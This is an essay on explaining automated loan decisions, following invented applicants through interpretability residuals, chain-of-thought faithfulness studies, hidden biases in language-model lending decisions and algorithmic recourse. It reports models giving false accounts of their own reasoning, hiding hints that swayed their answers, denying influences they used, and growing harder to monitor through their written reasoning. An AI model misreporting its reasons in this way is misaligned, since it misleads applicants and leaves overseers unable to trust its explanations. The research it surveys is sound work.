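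An individual case can be much worse, as with Ben. In one test, someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused it. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Error nodes also don't count everything a graph fails to explain. The method takes as given which earlier words the model attends to at each step. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of a feature active on option B, but not how Claude had recognised 1945 as the right year. A graph with no error nodes could have the same gap.

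### Noise, hidden patterns and expert knowledge

Ben's residual of −15 could be noise, an accident of which past borrowers were in the training data. The model would give Ben −15 every time, but if the bank retrained it on a different sample of borrowers, he might get +8. The bank can test for this by retraining the model on several different samples and comparing the results. It can also check whether the residual improves predictions for borrowers who weren't in the training data. If it doesn't, the bank has no evidence that the −15 reflects anything about Ben.

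The residual could also follow a pattern that nobody has found yet. Researchers can look for one by trying to predict the residual from the inputs. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for the errors that sparse autoencoders make when reconstructing a language model's activations. A simple weighted sum of the activations predicted about half of the error and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders mostly made large errors on the same passages of text as smaller ones. Pure noise wouldn't be this regular, so at least part of the error has structure that the autoencoders missed.

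Suppose Ana's bank found that the residual was usually close to −15 for people with no missed payments and savings of less than an eighth of their yearly income. It could add this to the postcard rule as a fourth line. Ben would then have a reason for his refusal and could argue that it was a bad one. The bank might also find a worse pattern, such as a residual that averages zero over all applicants but +8 for men and −8 for women. It would notice this only if it compared the two groups.

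Finally, the bank's statisticians might understand the −15 quite well but have no way to explain it to Ben. Günther and colleagues warn that even common explanations such as SHAP take expert knowledge to interpret correctly. In that case, his score has three parts:

f(x) = what Ben can follow + what only experts can follow + what nobody can explain

Suppose the statisticians can trace 12 of the 15 points to dozens of small interactions, each supported by sound evidence. Ben's score is then 560 − 12 − 3 = 545. The statisticians can explain the score down to 548, which is already below the threshold, so they know why the bank refused him. Ben can follow the calculation only as far as 560, which is above the threshold, so he still can't see why he was refused.

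Attribution graphs have a similar problem. Even after researchers remove the less important nodes, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and Ameisen and colleagues found it difficult to summarize one. They had more success summarizing how Claude does simple addition. To add 36 and 59, it works out the last digit along one path and the rough size of the answer along another, then combines them. Addition is unusually easy to study because the researchers could test every pair of numbers below 100, but they still mislabelled some features when they relied only on examples of text. They expect features involved in something like refusing a request to be much harder to tell apart.

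### Do better tools shrink the residual or move it?

Some of the improvements are real. Delisle and Tan reduced the hidden part of the error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B by handling the dominant direction separately, although the other models improved by less than 5%. Ameisen and colleagues got better graphs by using more features, with diminishing returns. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a library of more than 33,000 concepts into language models from the start. With more computing power for training, the models relied more on concepts and less on the residual. But the design also includes concepts that people haven't labelled in advance, so the residual can shrink faster than people's understanding grows.

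Engels and colleagues found signs that the unexplained error has a lower limit. In the middle layers they studied, larger autoencoders reduced the part of the error that a weighted sum could predict, while the rest stayed roughly constant. When they trained new autoencoders on the rest, the resulting features were harder to interpret. Larger autoencoders of the same type probably won't break down this remaining error, though better methods may.

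An explanation that is too simple can push information into the residual. One of Debot and Marra's tasks was to add two handwritten digits. The named concepts were the digits, so they contained all the information needed. But models whose final step could only weigh and add up concepts couldn't compute the answer from them. These models were accurate only when they depended completely on the side channel, and very inaccurate when they didn't depend on it. The postcard rule has the same limitation, so any effect that depends on a combination of inputs ends up in the residual.

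Adding the combinations to the explanation would account for the unexplained points, but in a form that only experts could follow. Three inputs form only three pairs, while 20 inputs form 190. A letter that listed the points for every pair would be accurate but almost useless to Ben.

The residual can also shrink because the explanation has become less faithful. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tested cross-layer transcoders on a toy model whose workings the researchers already knew. The model reached its answers in several steps, but the transcoder reproduced those answers and described them as a sum of one-step shortcuts. Training encouraged this through the usual penalty for using many features. Someone who looked only at the size of the error would have judged the explanation a success. To catch the mistake, they would have to change something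 inside the model and check whether the result matched the explanation's prediction.

The bank would need to explain more than 10 of Ben's 15 missing points before the explained part of his score alone led to a refusal. A better tool might raise the 98% to 99% without explaining any of those points. The bank can check by recalculating the explained part of his score with the better tool. If the result is still 550 or more, the bank is still refusing him for something nobody can put into words.

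## Can a language model give the real reasons for its output?

Nobody can put Ben's −15 into words, but if the bank gave a language model Ben's file and score and asked why he had failed, it would probably write a fluent explanation that cited his modest savings. That explanation would be no more reliable than the clerk's story about Ana's missed payment, because the language model didn't calculate the score and has no access to the bank model's calculation.

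Asking a language model to explain a decision makes more sense when the model made the decision itself. Suppose Ana takes the same file to a second lender, where a language model reads each application, writes "approve" or "refuse", and then gives its reasons. It refuses her and cites the missed payment.

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, each time running a calculation on all the text so far and picking a likely continuation. It therefore produces "refuse" first and the sentence about the missed payment later. Some results of the earlier calculation remain available inside the network while it writes the explanation, so the explanation could in principle be accurate. But training mostly rewards a model for continuing text as people would and for giving answers that people rate highly. A plausible explanation can meet both criteria without matching the calculation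 that produced "refuse".

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's study of addition is a rare case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with its internal workings. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one for the last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. The first path relies on a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

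The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced how Claude produced 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to add as training adjusted its internal numbers, by whatever route worked, until its sums came out right. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. Its explanation is a good way to check that 95 is correct, but a false account of how the model got 95.

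In another of their examples, the model fitted its working to an answer it had already been given. The researchers asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model couldn't calculate that cosine, but it wrote out a solution in which the cosine was 0.8. The tracing showed that it had found the 0.8 by working backwards from the 4. A lending model could similarly settle on a refusal first and then describe Ana's finances in whatever way supports it.

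These examples show that such mismatches happen, but not how often. The tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the texts the team tried. It also describes a simplified copy of the model, with error nodes for whatever the copy misses. The second lender couldn't rely on it to check the reasons for each refusal.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can estimate how often stated reasons leave out a real cause by planting the cause themselves. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of this test. The researchers choose questions that a model answers correctly and add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the wrong answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. A second model then reads the written reasoning and judges whether it admits the hint's influence:

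faithfulness score = switched answers whose reasoning admits the hint's influence ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted one

Suppose the hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000, and the reasoning mentions the hint's influence in 50 of those. The score is 50 ÷ 200 = 25%. It leaves out the other 800 answers because the hint didn't visibly change them.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports an early version of the test. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long since replaced, 13 kinds of reasoning question. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer. In another, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was "A". These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

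By 2025 developers were selling reasoning models, which they train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Anthropic's Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The chains that left out the hint were usually longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that reasoning models have also denied seeing any hint while giving the hinted answer.

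It also matters whether one reads the model's chain of thought or the final answer shown to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) checked both in 10,506 cases where misleading hints had influenced the answer, using 12 openly available reasoning models.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
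| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read both texts would have learned about the hint in 88% of cases, compared with 33% for someone who read only the final answers. Ana would normally see only the final answer, since a lender would send her the finished explanation without the chain of thought, which it might not even store.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that calling reasoning unfaithful because it leaves out a hint confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any short text has to leave out most of a huge calculation, and the steps it reports may still have helped to produce the answer. This is a fair objection to treating a score of 25% as proof that the other 75% of explanations are made up. It is a weaker defense of the explanation Ana receives. The postcard rule is faithful but incomplete, and it doesn't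 explain Ben's refusal. An incomplete chain of thought can fail him in the same way if it leaves out the factor that changed the outcome.

### When the model doesn't need to write anything down

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't get the answer without it. A model that has to multiply two long numbers may need to write down the intermediate results, and changing one of them would then change the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after the answer is settled, so the later steps don't contribute to it.

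A loan decision seems closer to the second situation. A modern model can probably weigh income, savings and a missed payment without writing anything, so the text it produces need not include its real reasons.

Models are also becoming less dependent on written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a 2026 OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues found that models that predict text better are also better at solving problems without a chain of thought. Later stages of training can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. The researchers call their measures of these two abilities imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading what they write.

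The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, has seen the same trend. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The institute is mainly concerned with catching AI agents that do something harmful, but a lender that relies on written reasoning to explain refusals depends on many of the same properties.

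### Changing one fact about the applicant

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to real lending than quiz questions with hints. Seven language models decided on 2,500 invented loan applications, 1,336 job applications and 1,500 university applications. A program suggested attributes that might affect the decisions, such as gender or writing style, and for each one produced two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that attribute.

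The researchers counted an attribute as an unstated influence if it shifted decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain and was cited in no more than 30% of the written reasons among the pairs where the decision changed.

Adding one sentence about an applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion, a net difference of about 90 approvals in 2,500. When the decision changed, the model's stated reasons cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, the model refused one version, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, but approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

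Each explanation would look reasonable on its own, and the ratio was accurate in both. An applicant could check every figure in the refusal and find nothing wrong. The problem shows up only when someone compares the two versions.

Several models also favoured women in all three kinds of decision, usually without mentioning gender in their explanations. Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.8 percentage points higher when the file presented the applicant as proficient in English, and 4.4 points higher when the application had a formal tone. If someone like Ana applied in her second language, she could be refused a loan because of how she wrote and receive a letter that gave her savings as the reason.

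Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, fair or not, and some unstated influences may be legitimate. The altered files may also have differed in more than the intended attribute, although a quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for this sort of reason. The researchers also tested whether the method could find deliberately hidden biases by telling one model to favour or penalise certain attributes without saying so. The method detected 34 of the 40.

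A model can mention an attribute without admitting that it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more than the other models did, and in loan decisions it sometimes described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The test counts such a dismissal as a mention, so a model could falsely deny using someone's ethnicity and still pass. A false denial would leave Ana worse off than silence, because it would discourage her from looking further.

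A lender also cannot assume that a model ignored something because the instructions told it to. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on applications to Japanese companies. All five scored female candidates higher, and the bias persisted despite explicit instructions to disregard names and gender.

These experiments measure influence across many applications. They can't show whether Ana's own refusal depended on her writing style, partly because a language model may give different decisions on the same file. To find out, the second lender would have to run each version of her file through the model many times and compare the refusal rates.

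### Training models to report on themselves

Models may explain their outputs poorly only because developers haven't trained them to do it well. Such training would work especially well only if a model had some access to its own internal states that an outside observer lacks.

There is limited evidence that language models can access their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic identified the pattern of internal activity that goes with a particular idea, added it to a model's activations while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the idea about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Because the idea appeared nowhere in the text, the model couldn't have found it by rereading the conversation.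 This result doesn't show that a model can explain why it refused someone a loan.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about their own workings, such as which parts of the input had affected an output. The researchers checked the answers against experiments on the models. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model could explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

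*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result on more varied behaviour. The researchers looked for odd responses to realistic prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. The old names had suggested a range that the code didn't produce.

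Researchers used thousands of these experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved a lot, and the improvement carried over to kinds of prompt they hadn't trained on. But the trained models predicted their behaviour only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had simply read the same conversation.

To test whether models have special access to their own internal states, the researchers trained each of two models on data about itself and about the other. A model with such access should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither did. Both had apparently learned about themselves as an outsider would, from examples of what they did.

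Training on full written explanations worked even less well. On new cases, the trained models' explanations helped weaker models predict what would happen but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This is worrying for anyone who wants to put such explanations in letters. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders, but none helped an AI investigator predict the effect of an edit better than reading the conversation alone did.

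The evidence on whether language models can access their own internal states is therefore mixed, and the answer may depend on the question. A model might be able to detect a strong, isolated signal in its own activations but not report which of many ordinary facts changed its decision.

### What people can report about their own reasons

Psychologists ran similar tests on people decades earlier. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

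Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements. They explain their judgements using common ideas about what usually causes them, and are right when those ideas happen to fit. In a related experiment published the same year, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had participants read about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor, in versions that varied details such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee in the interview. When participants said how much each detail had affected their judgement, their answers closely matched the guesses of other people who hadn't read about her. For most of the judgements, the participants' answers didn't match the real effects of the details.

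Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that this comparison was unfair because each participant had seen only one version of the file and couldn't know how they would have judged another. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the quality of a report depends on how one asks for it. People can often say accurately what they are attending to while they work on a problem, but they are much less reliable when asked afterwards why they did something.

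In a 2013 experiment by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Normally only a third noticed the swap, but 80% did when an interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen.

So people have partial access to how they decide, and careful questioning can improve it. Ana's second lender therefore couldn't guarantee a faithful explanation just by having a loan officer write it. These studies don't show what language models can do, since a model's reports come from a different process.

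### What the lender can call it

Unless a lender has checked that a language model's explanation gives the real reasons for a decision, the lender can honestly present it only as an argument for the decision, written by the system that made the decision.

The argument may still be useful. A loan officer could confirm that the missed payment is on Ana's file and consider whether it is a good enough reason to refuse her. If the officer then refuses her for that reason, the lender can adopt the argument as its own justification and defend it. If the officer merely signs the text, the decision is still the model's.

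The lender can also test the model's explanation. Suppose it runs Ana's file 30 times and the model refuses her 27 times. The lender then deletes the missed payment and runs the file another 30 times, and the model refuses her 26 times. The missed payment made little or no difference, even if the model gave it as the reason. When the lender restores the missed payment and raises her income to €39,000, the model refuses her only twice.

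Copying the original text into the lender's letter would have given Ana a false reason, which neither Regulation B nor the CJEU's ruling allows. In a letter based on the test, the lender could tell her that the system approved her application in 28 of 30 runs when only her income was changed, to €39,000. The lender could defend that statement, but it wouldn't know whether her prose style had also counted against her until it tested that too.

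## Can people use an explanation to improve or overturn a decision?

Both lenders can now truthfully tell Ana that she would probably have got the loan with a higher income. That could help her plan a new application, but it gives her no grounds to challenge the refusal if she thinks it was a mistake. She needs different information to overturn a decision than to get a better one next time, and the unexplained part of the decision makes both harder.

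### Changes within a person's power

A plain counterfactual search can advise someone to become younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, prevent this by limiting the program to changes the person could actually make:

find the action a that minimises cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the person's file, f is the model, and A(x) is the set of changes open to that person. Age stays fixed, someone can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of credit cards has to be a whole number. For a model that adds up points, as the postcard rule does, the program either finds the easiest change that leads to approval or proves that none exists. An ordinary search can't prove this, because it might miss a change that would work.

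Even a simple, fully published model can leave people with no way to get approved. Ustun and colleagues trained several simple models to predict default among 30,000 credit-card customers. A training setting that made the models use fewer inputs hardly affected their accuracy, but at its stronger levels, some customers could do nothing to get approved. This was because one input recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, which no later behaviour could change. They suggest recording only recent defaults instead.

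If Ana's missed payment stays on her file forever, she can never regain those 20 points, though she could make up for them by earning €5,000 more. If the bank ignored missed payments after three years, she could raise the explained part of her score to 540 just by waiting.

The effort needed to get approved also depends on whose records the bank used to train its model. In another test, the researchers left everyone under 35 out of the training data, because lenders often have few records of young borrowers. The typical young adult then had to move at least one input by 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. Someone who must move from the 20th percentile of income to the 86th has no realistic way to get approved.

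Changes that are possible in general may be impossible for a particular person. Someone who cares for a sick parent, for example, may be unable to work longer hours. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking people beforehand which inputs they can't change and how hard they would find it to change the others. When the program ruled out the inputs people said they couldn't change, it often had no realistic recommendation that would work. Taking difficulty into account caused this problem less, but the program still sometimes recommended the change a person liked least. Including people's answers also revealed differences between social groups in how hard recourse was, which the usual analysis had hidden. A bank that doesn't ask will produce advice for more people, but some of them won't be able to follow it.

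### One change leads to others

A counterfactual describes a file that would pass. It doesn't explain how to get there, and it usually treats the inputs as if each could change by itself. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show the problem with an applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

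The applicant is $25,000 short on this measure, so the standard advice would be to earn $25,000 more or save $5,000 more. But suppose people in this position save 30% of what they earn. A $10,000 raise would then add $3,000 to the applicant's savings. Because each dollar saved counts as five, the raise and the savings together would add $25,000 to the measure, and the applicant would pass.

To work this out for one person, Karimi and colleagues use a causal model, a set of equations that describes how each input depends on others. The program sets the input that the person acts on to its new value, then updates everything that depends on it. For savings that depend on income, the update is:

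new savings = old savings + savings predicted from new income − savings predicted from old income

An estimate that starts from Ana's old savings keeps whatever is particular to her, such as an inheritance. Suppose she would save a fifth of any extra income. A raise of €7,000 would add 28 points directly and another 7 through €1,400 in extra savings. If the residual stayed at −5, she would score exactly 550, so the usual advice to earn €8,750 more overstates the raise she needs.

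Side effects can also make the advice fail. If the better-paid job were in another city and moving cost Ana €1,000 of her savings, the full €8,750 raise would bring her only to 545.

Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice for 50 people whom a model had classed as bad risks in a German credit dataset. Advice that ignored causes required on average 39% more effort than causal advice under a logistic regression and 65% more under a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the advice that ignored causes amounted to waiting six years. The causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, partly because a smaller loan would also have a shorter term.

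These savings depend on the causal model being right. The researchers estimated theirs by fitting straight lines to the data, and their proofs assume that no unrecorded factor influences several inputs at once. A bank can see that its richer customers save more, but whether Ana would save more if she earned more is much harder to know. If the bank wrongly assumes that she would, she will fall short.

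### What the residual costs Ana

Suppose Ana gets a raise of €8,750 and nothing else changes in the explained part of her score. She reapplies a year later with an explained part of 555. If the residual has fallen from −5 to −15, the bank refuses her again.

| | First application | After the advised raise | After a larger raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €38,750 | €41,250 |
| **Explained part** | **520** | **555** | **565** |
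| Residual | −5 | −15 | −15 |
| **Final score** | **515** | **540** | **550** |

The bank can't know exactly what Ana's file will contain when she returns, so it can't know which residual she will get. As with the promise about savings, it can guarantee approval only by asking for an explained part of 565. She would then need a raise of €11,250 a year, which is €2,500, or 29%, more than the original advice. The bank gains whatever accuracy the residual adds, but Ana needs a larger raise to be sure of approval because the residual is unpredictable.

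The limit of 15 points also holds only for the bank's current model. Banks retrain their models, and a new one can be just as accurate while treating Ana differently. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, search for advice that would survive such a change. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, they approximate all the other sets of weights that fit the training data almost as well, then require approval from the least favourable:

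current model's score for the new file − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ threshold

The subtracted term is a safety margin. In it, x is the new file, ε sets how much worse another model may fit the data and still be considered, and H measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights change. If the bank has many similar past borrowers, even small changes to the weights spoil the fit, so the margin is small, but an unusual file needs a larger one.

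Turbal and colleagues prove that, for models of this kind, protection against more alternatives always requires a larger change from the applicant. They also measured how much larger for neural networks trained on credit data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. When they retrained the network from different random starting points, advice from a rival method called T:Rex survived every retraining for 83% of people. Advice from their own method survived for everyone, but required changes 13% larger. Against a tougher set of alternatives, made by deliberately disturbing the network's weights, T:Rex's advice survived for nobody, while theirs still survived for everyone, with changes 83% larger.

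*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) tested 24 similarly accurate models that added up weighted inputs, all trained on German credit data. It measured how many people could get approved with a fixed amount of effort, roughly that of moving one input by two standard deviations.

| What the applicant needs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Approval from one model, averaged over the 24 | 92.5% |
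| Approval from every model, with a different change allowed for each | 64.4% |
| Approval from every model with the same change | 57.2% |

Most of the drop occurs even without requiring a single change to satisfy every model. For over a third of applicants, at least one of the 24 models could not be satisfied by any change within that limit. When the limit on changes was two and a half times as large, a single change satisfied all the models for 99.7% of them.

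Testing advice against a list of models doesn't protect people from a model that isn't on the list. On another credit dataset, Jabbari's method found changes that all 24 models accepted for every applicant tested. Jabbari then drew 50 new models of similar quality, and no applicant's change satisfied all 50. Turbal and colleagues' method succeeded for 99% of applicants in that test. On the German data with the larger budget, however, it succeeded for only 27%, while Jabbari's succeeded for 99%. A bank couldn't safely choose between them without testing both on its own data.

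The bank could also take on the risk itself by honouring its old advice for a year or two after retraining the model. Ana would then only have to meet the criteria of the model the bank used when it refused her.

The burden of recourse falls more heavily on some groups than on others. Suppose a bank refuses 40% of applicants from one group and 20% from another, and each refused applicant needs to save €5,000 to be approved. Averaged over all applicants, that is €2,000 per person in the first group and €1,000 in the second. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) warns that the usual comparisons miss this difference, and that wrongful refusals add to it. Letting people spend more money or effort on recourse doesn't always narrow the gap between groups. When Jabbari doubled that budget, the difference in success between younger and older borrowers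 fell from 36.7 to 19.6 percentage points on one dataset, but the difference between men and women grew from 7.0 to 16.5 points on data about criminal defendants. Many of these estimates were very uncertain.

### Three ways a decision can be wrong

All this advice assumes that the bank was right to refuse Ana and that she should change. Huang and Grote examine whether a counterfactual would help the affected person notice when a decision is faulty.

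Counterfactual explanations can help people challenge discrimination. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers' software rejected him after a personality test. The relevant counterfactual is that he would have got an interview if he had scored better on the test. Without that explanation, he could hardly claim that the test had kept him from getting a job. But he would also have to show that his illness had lowered his score and had little bearing on the work. A counterfactual about race needs less supporting evidence. If changing only the recorded race from Black to white turns a rejection into an interview, that alone is enough to demand a review.

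Counterfactuals of this kind mostly concern things a person can't change, such as race, sex or age, so a recourse program leaves them out by design. This spares Ana useless advice, but it also hides the evidence she would need to prove discrimination. The bank therefore can't serve both purposes with one counterfactual. Huang and Grote argue that she should be free to rely on any counterfactual that exposes a forbidden reason, even if some smaller change would also have got her approved.

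Checking each characteristic separately isn't enough either. A model might still reject a Black woman if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept her if both were. With n characteristics that each have one alternative value, the number of combinations to check is

2ⁿ − 1

Three characteristics give 7 combinations, ten give 1,023 and thirty give more than a billion. A computer could check 1,023 combinations quickly, but Ana could hardly read that many counterfactuals. Someone would also have to decide which characteristics belong on the list.

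Even a complete list would miss indirect discrimination. Ana's bank doesn't enter applicants' sex into its model, so there would be no entry for sex to switch, even if the residual were lower for women.

In another case, the model is accurate overall but has learned a pattern that doesn't fit the individual. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classes as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he wouldn't be at high risk if he weren't vegan. This makes sense for most people, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which pattern to dispute, though he needs some medical knowledge to see why it doesn't apply to him.

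Ana could make a similar argument about her missed payment if she had been in hospital at the time. The bank could truthfully tell Ben that another €1,250 of income would have got him approved if his residual had stayed at −15. But he can't argue that the pattern behind the −15 doesn't fit him, because nobody knows what the pattern is.

In the last case, the decision rests on wrong data. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has wrongly recorded her debt-to-income ratio as too high. If the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, she could work out that hers already was. But that is only one of the possible counterfactuals, and she would be lucky to receive it.

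If the missed payment on Ana's file really belonged to another customer, a search for single changes that lead to approval would probably miss the error, because removing the missed payment wouldn't be enough unless the residual rose too. As Huang and Grote point out, the simplest remedy is to show people the data on file and ask whether it is correct. Ana would spot the error at once, and the bank could correct it and rerun the model.

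### Letting the applicant ask the questions

Because no single counterfactual is enough, Huang and Grote want people to be able to test several of their own, with help from a case worker. Ana could base her questions on things she knows about her life that the bank doesn't.

The case worker is there because people often don't know which facts matter. Behm knew about his bipolar disorder but may not have realised that it could affect a personality test. A case worker who had handled similar complaints could ask whether it had affected his results.

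Every answer also reveals something about the model. If Ana's bank used only the postcard rule and returned exact scores, someone could work out all four of the rule's numbers with four well-chosen questions. Returning only "approved" or "refused" would reveal less, but Ana would also learn less. Banks have reason to worry; Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced effort to reverse-engineer the SCHUFA score in Germany. Enough answers can also expose sensitive information about other people from the data used to train the model. Techniques exist to prevent this, but they work only if the number of questions is limited.

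That limit weakens the proposal where people need it most. Twenty questions would cover about 2% of the 1,023 combinations of ten characteristics. A good case worker would choose better than chance, but might still miss the combination that mattered. Huang and Grote accept that finding evidence is not guaranteed, and they leave open how much burden is tolerable. They also note that people who learn how a model works can game it, and that those already well off are best placed to do so.

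Their proposal doesn't settle who should employ the case worker. If the bank did, Ana would depend on her opponent's employee to find the bank's mistakes. An independent examiner with a duty of confidentiality could run far more tests than Ana and pass on only the relevant results. The examiner would see the sensitive material instead of Ana, which would protect privacy much as the CJEU's procedure protects trade secrets. The expense would be easier to justify for a mortgage than for a €10 phone contract.

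### Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A 2021 review by Keane and colleagues, which *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites, found that only 21% of studies tested a particular counterfactual method on users, and only 7% compared methods in user tests. "Cost" in the recourse experiments is therefore mostly a measure of the distance between an applicant's original file and the changed version, and nobody has asked applicants whether it matches the effort of making the change.

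There is more evidence about whether explanations make decisions seem fair. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair when they got clear reasons specific to the case. The reasons had this effect whether a person or a machine had decided, and they narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions.

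The content of an explanation also affects how fair people think a decision is. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), 209 participants judged a hiring decision by an AI system. Some read a discriminatory explanation, some read one about the applicant's experience, and some read none. Those who read the discriminatory explanation found the decision more unfair than either of the other groups did. Which version participants read accounted for about a third of the variation in their fairness ratings (partial eta squared 0.33), a large effect. Participants also rated systems that gave an explanation as more explainable, whether or not the explanation was discriminatory. Those ratings measure participants' impressions, not whether they understood how the system worked, and participants were judging a decision about someone else.

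People can also find an automated decision fair for reasons that have little to do with its explanation. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) collected comments from laypeople about automated loan decisions. One participant approved because "everybody is judged according to the same rules", while others objected that statistics lack humanity. Ana's bank could satisfy the first participant because it runs every applicant through the same formula, even though nobody can explain part of that formula.

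An explanation that makes a wrong decision seem fair could do harm. The closest evidence is about people who make decisions with an AI system's help. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations made participants more accurate overall and better at recognising that a model was unfair, but their own decisions became less fair. They accepted fewer women, while their acceptance of men didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have helped participants rationalise the model's unfair predictions instead of challenging them.

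*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) has a better result. It reports that explanations based on definitions of fairness made people's parole decisions fairer. The 48 participants made decisions alone, with an AI system's help, and with AI help that included these explanations. Neither experiment shows how a refused applicant would react. Ana has far more reason than a volunteer to look for a mistake, but she has less information.

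Large field experiments show that information about credit can change what borrowers do with their money. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman's *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* studied more than 400,000 people with student loans. Those who received messages saying they could look up their credit score made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. In Liao, Martin and Wang's *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, warnings about credit reporting reduced default rates by 3.7 to 7 percentage points. But these borrowers learned about their scores or about credit reporting in general, and none of them received an explanation of a refusal.

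None of these studies gave people an explanation of a real decision against them and then followed what happened. They can't show whether an explanation would help Ana get a loan next time or win an appeal, or whether a plausible letter would persuade her to drop a justified complaint.

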